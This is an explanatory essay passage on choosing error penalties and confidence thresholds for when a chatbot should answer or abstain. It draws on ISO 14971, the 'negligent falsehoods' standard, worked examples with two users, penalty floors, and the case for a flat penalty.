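**Regulators** can collect reports of harm from many companies and require changes. They already apply something like stakes-weighting to medical devices. Manufacturers commonly follow an international standard, ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the simplest version, they multiply the two.

For a chatbot, the risk of answering would be (1 − p) × H, where H is the expected harm of a wrong answer. With risk capped at 0.9 points, the chatbot needs a confidence of 0.90 when H is 9 and 0.991 when H is 99, close to the thresholds from the answer-or-abstain rule. When H is 1, though, the cap allows an answer that is only 10 percent likely to be right, because it doesn't account for how little good such an answer would do.

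Many manufacturers rank probability and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the ranks, instead of using the actual values. A very likely nuisance and a very unlikely death can then both score 5. The standard also lets manufacturers set their own limits for acceptable risk, so a regulator that relies on it reviews the weights but doesn't set them. These rules may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use.

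A regulator's conflict of interest usually favors caution. The public may blame the regulator for a death that follows an answer it allowed, but few people will trace a death to an answer a chatbot withheld.

### A standard for negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose new institutions for this job in *Truthful AI*. Some would evaluate AI systems before release, and others would judge their statements afterwards. They want systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is easier to enforce than a ban on lying because nobody has to prove that a system intended to deceive.

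Someone still has to set the standard's threshold by deciding what chance of error is unacceptable. A 10 percent limit for every statement would set t at 0.9 for films and doses alike. An institution could instead allow 10 percent for films and 1 percent for doses, but that would again raise the question of who sets the weights. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. Control over the weights would add to that danger, because an official could make errors on one side of a political dispute count more than errors on the other.

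### One penalty for two people

Even a well-informed and impartial institution would have trouble choosing one λ for everyone. Suppose Ada and Ben both ask whether a museum is open on Mondays. Ada lives around the corner, so her λ is 1. Ben would have to travel three hours, so his λ is 9. The chatbot is 70 percent sure of its answer.

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer both | 0.4 | −2 | −1.6 |
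| Use the average, λ = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use each person's own λ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the average penalty, the threshold is 0.83 and the chatbot declines to answer either of them. This is better than answering both, but Ada loses an answer she would have been right to want. If the chatbot is 85 percent sure, it answers both, which leaves Ben worse off, with an expected score of −0.5. The compromise is therefore too strict for Ada at some levels of confidence and too lenient for Ben at others.

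Averaging also assumes that a right answer is worth the same to both. An error penalty is only the ratio of a person's loss from a wrong answer to the same person's gain from a right one. If Ada gains 10 points from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one, her λ is still 1. Answering both then scores 4 for Ada and −2 for Ben, a total of 2, so the chatbot should answer. The best shared penalty is their combined losses divided by their combined gains, 19/11 or about 1.7, which can't be calculated from the two values of λ alone.

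The number of people on each side matters too. If there are nine people like Ada for every Ben, all with the original stakes, the average λ is 1.8 and the chatbot answers at 70 percent. The total is positive, at 9 × 0.4 − 2 = 1.6 points, but it doesn't show whether it is fair for each Ben to lose 2 points so that nine Adas can gain 0.4 each.

### Ways to avoid a single penalty

The chatbot could ask Ada and Ben whether they want its best guess or only an answer it is sure of. This would get the best total in the table. Models often respond weakly to a threshold in the prompt, so the developer would probably have to apply it outside the model. But users rarely state a threshold, and a chatbot that asked before every answer would be tiresome, so the chatbot still needs a default.

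It could also follow Jeffrey and tell both of them that there is a 70 percent chance the museum is open. Ada can then walk over, and Ben can call the museum first. This works only if people like Ben take the warning seriously. If there are as many people like Ada as people like Ben, declining to answer is better when more than one in five of those like Ben set out without checking, because 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

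A published schedule of penalties for each kind of question could supply the default. It wouldn't distinguish Ada from Ben, who ask the same question, but people could see the numbers and object to them. This is close to what Rudner wanted. He thought scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that ignoring these judgments leaves part of the scientific method "out of control". Someone independent should decide which category each question belongs to, because a developer could otherwise assign the lowest penalties to the subjects its model handles worst.

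A benchmark can state the penalty in each question and report results over a range of penalties, so nobody has to settle on one number. Buyers can look at the part of the range that suits them. In their clinical version of this method, Flores and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit, which they find more intuitive than specifying a curve. Choosing the limits is still a value judgment, though people who disagree about the exact penalty may agree on a range. A model that does well at every penalty, like an omnipredictor, still needs one λ when Ben asks his question.

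None of this protects people who aren't part of the conversation. A developer or regulator could protect them by setting a floor for λ, so that the chatbot uses the higher of the floor and the user's λ. If the floor for children's doses is 99, a nurse who asks for a quick guess can't lower the threshold below 0.99. OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. Constantin reports that most are defaults that users and businesses can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

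A floor must also account for the harm of not answering. Suppose that, when a child is choking, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 99 and no answer loses 50. The threshold for answering is then (99 − 50)/100 = 0.49. A floor of 99 with no penalty for silence would raise the threshold to 0.99, and the chatbot would withhold an answer that was 90 percent likely to save the child.

These methods work best together. A published schedule can supply the default, users can change it for risks that only they bear, and floors can protect everyone else.

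### The case for a flat penalty

A developer could avoid all these choices by giving every false statement the same penalty. This is simple, and an outsider can check the result by counting errors. Checking a weighted score also requires checking the weights, which experts disagree about. Different weights can reverse the ranking of two models, so a developer who sets the weights may be able to decide which model ranks higher.

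A flat penalty also protects against harms that nobody can trace to a particular user. One wrong film date hurts almost no one, but people copy chatbots' errors into articles, and later models may learn to repeat them.

However, weighting all errors equally is also a choice of weights. Flores and colleagues grant that accuracy is neutral in a way, but object that it treats errors with very different consequences as equally serious. Someone also has to choose the size of a flat penalty. With λ = 1, a chatbot should give a drug dose when it is only 51 percent sure, while with λ = 99 it should refuse to give a film date even when it is 98 percent sure.

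The moral argument for a flat penalty is that the duty to be honest doesn't vary with the consequences. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. On this view, a developer who penalizes a false film release date less than a false drug dose treats some dishonesty as acceptable.

But a duty not to lie is a duty not to assert what one doesn't believe, so an honest mistake doesn't violate it. A chatbot that is 70 percent sure of a dose or a film date but claims to be certain is dishonest. If it admits its doubt, it is honest in both cases, and the duty doesn't determine whether 70 percent is enough to answer. The moral argument therefore supports holding a model's stated confidence to the same standard on every subject, while leaving the developer free to require more confidence for a dose than for a film date.
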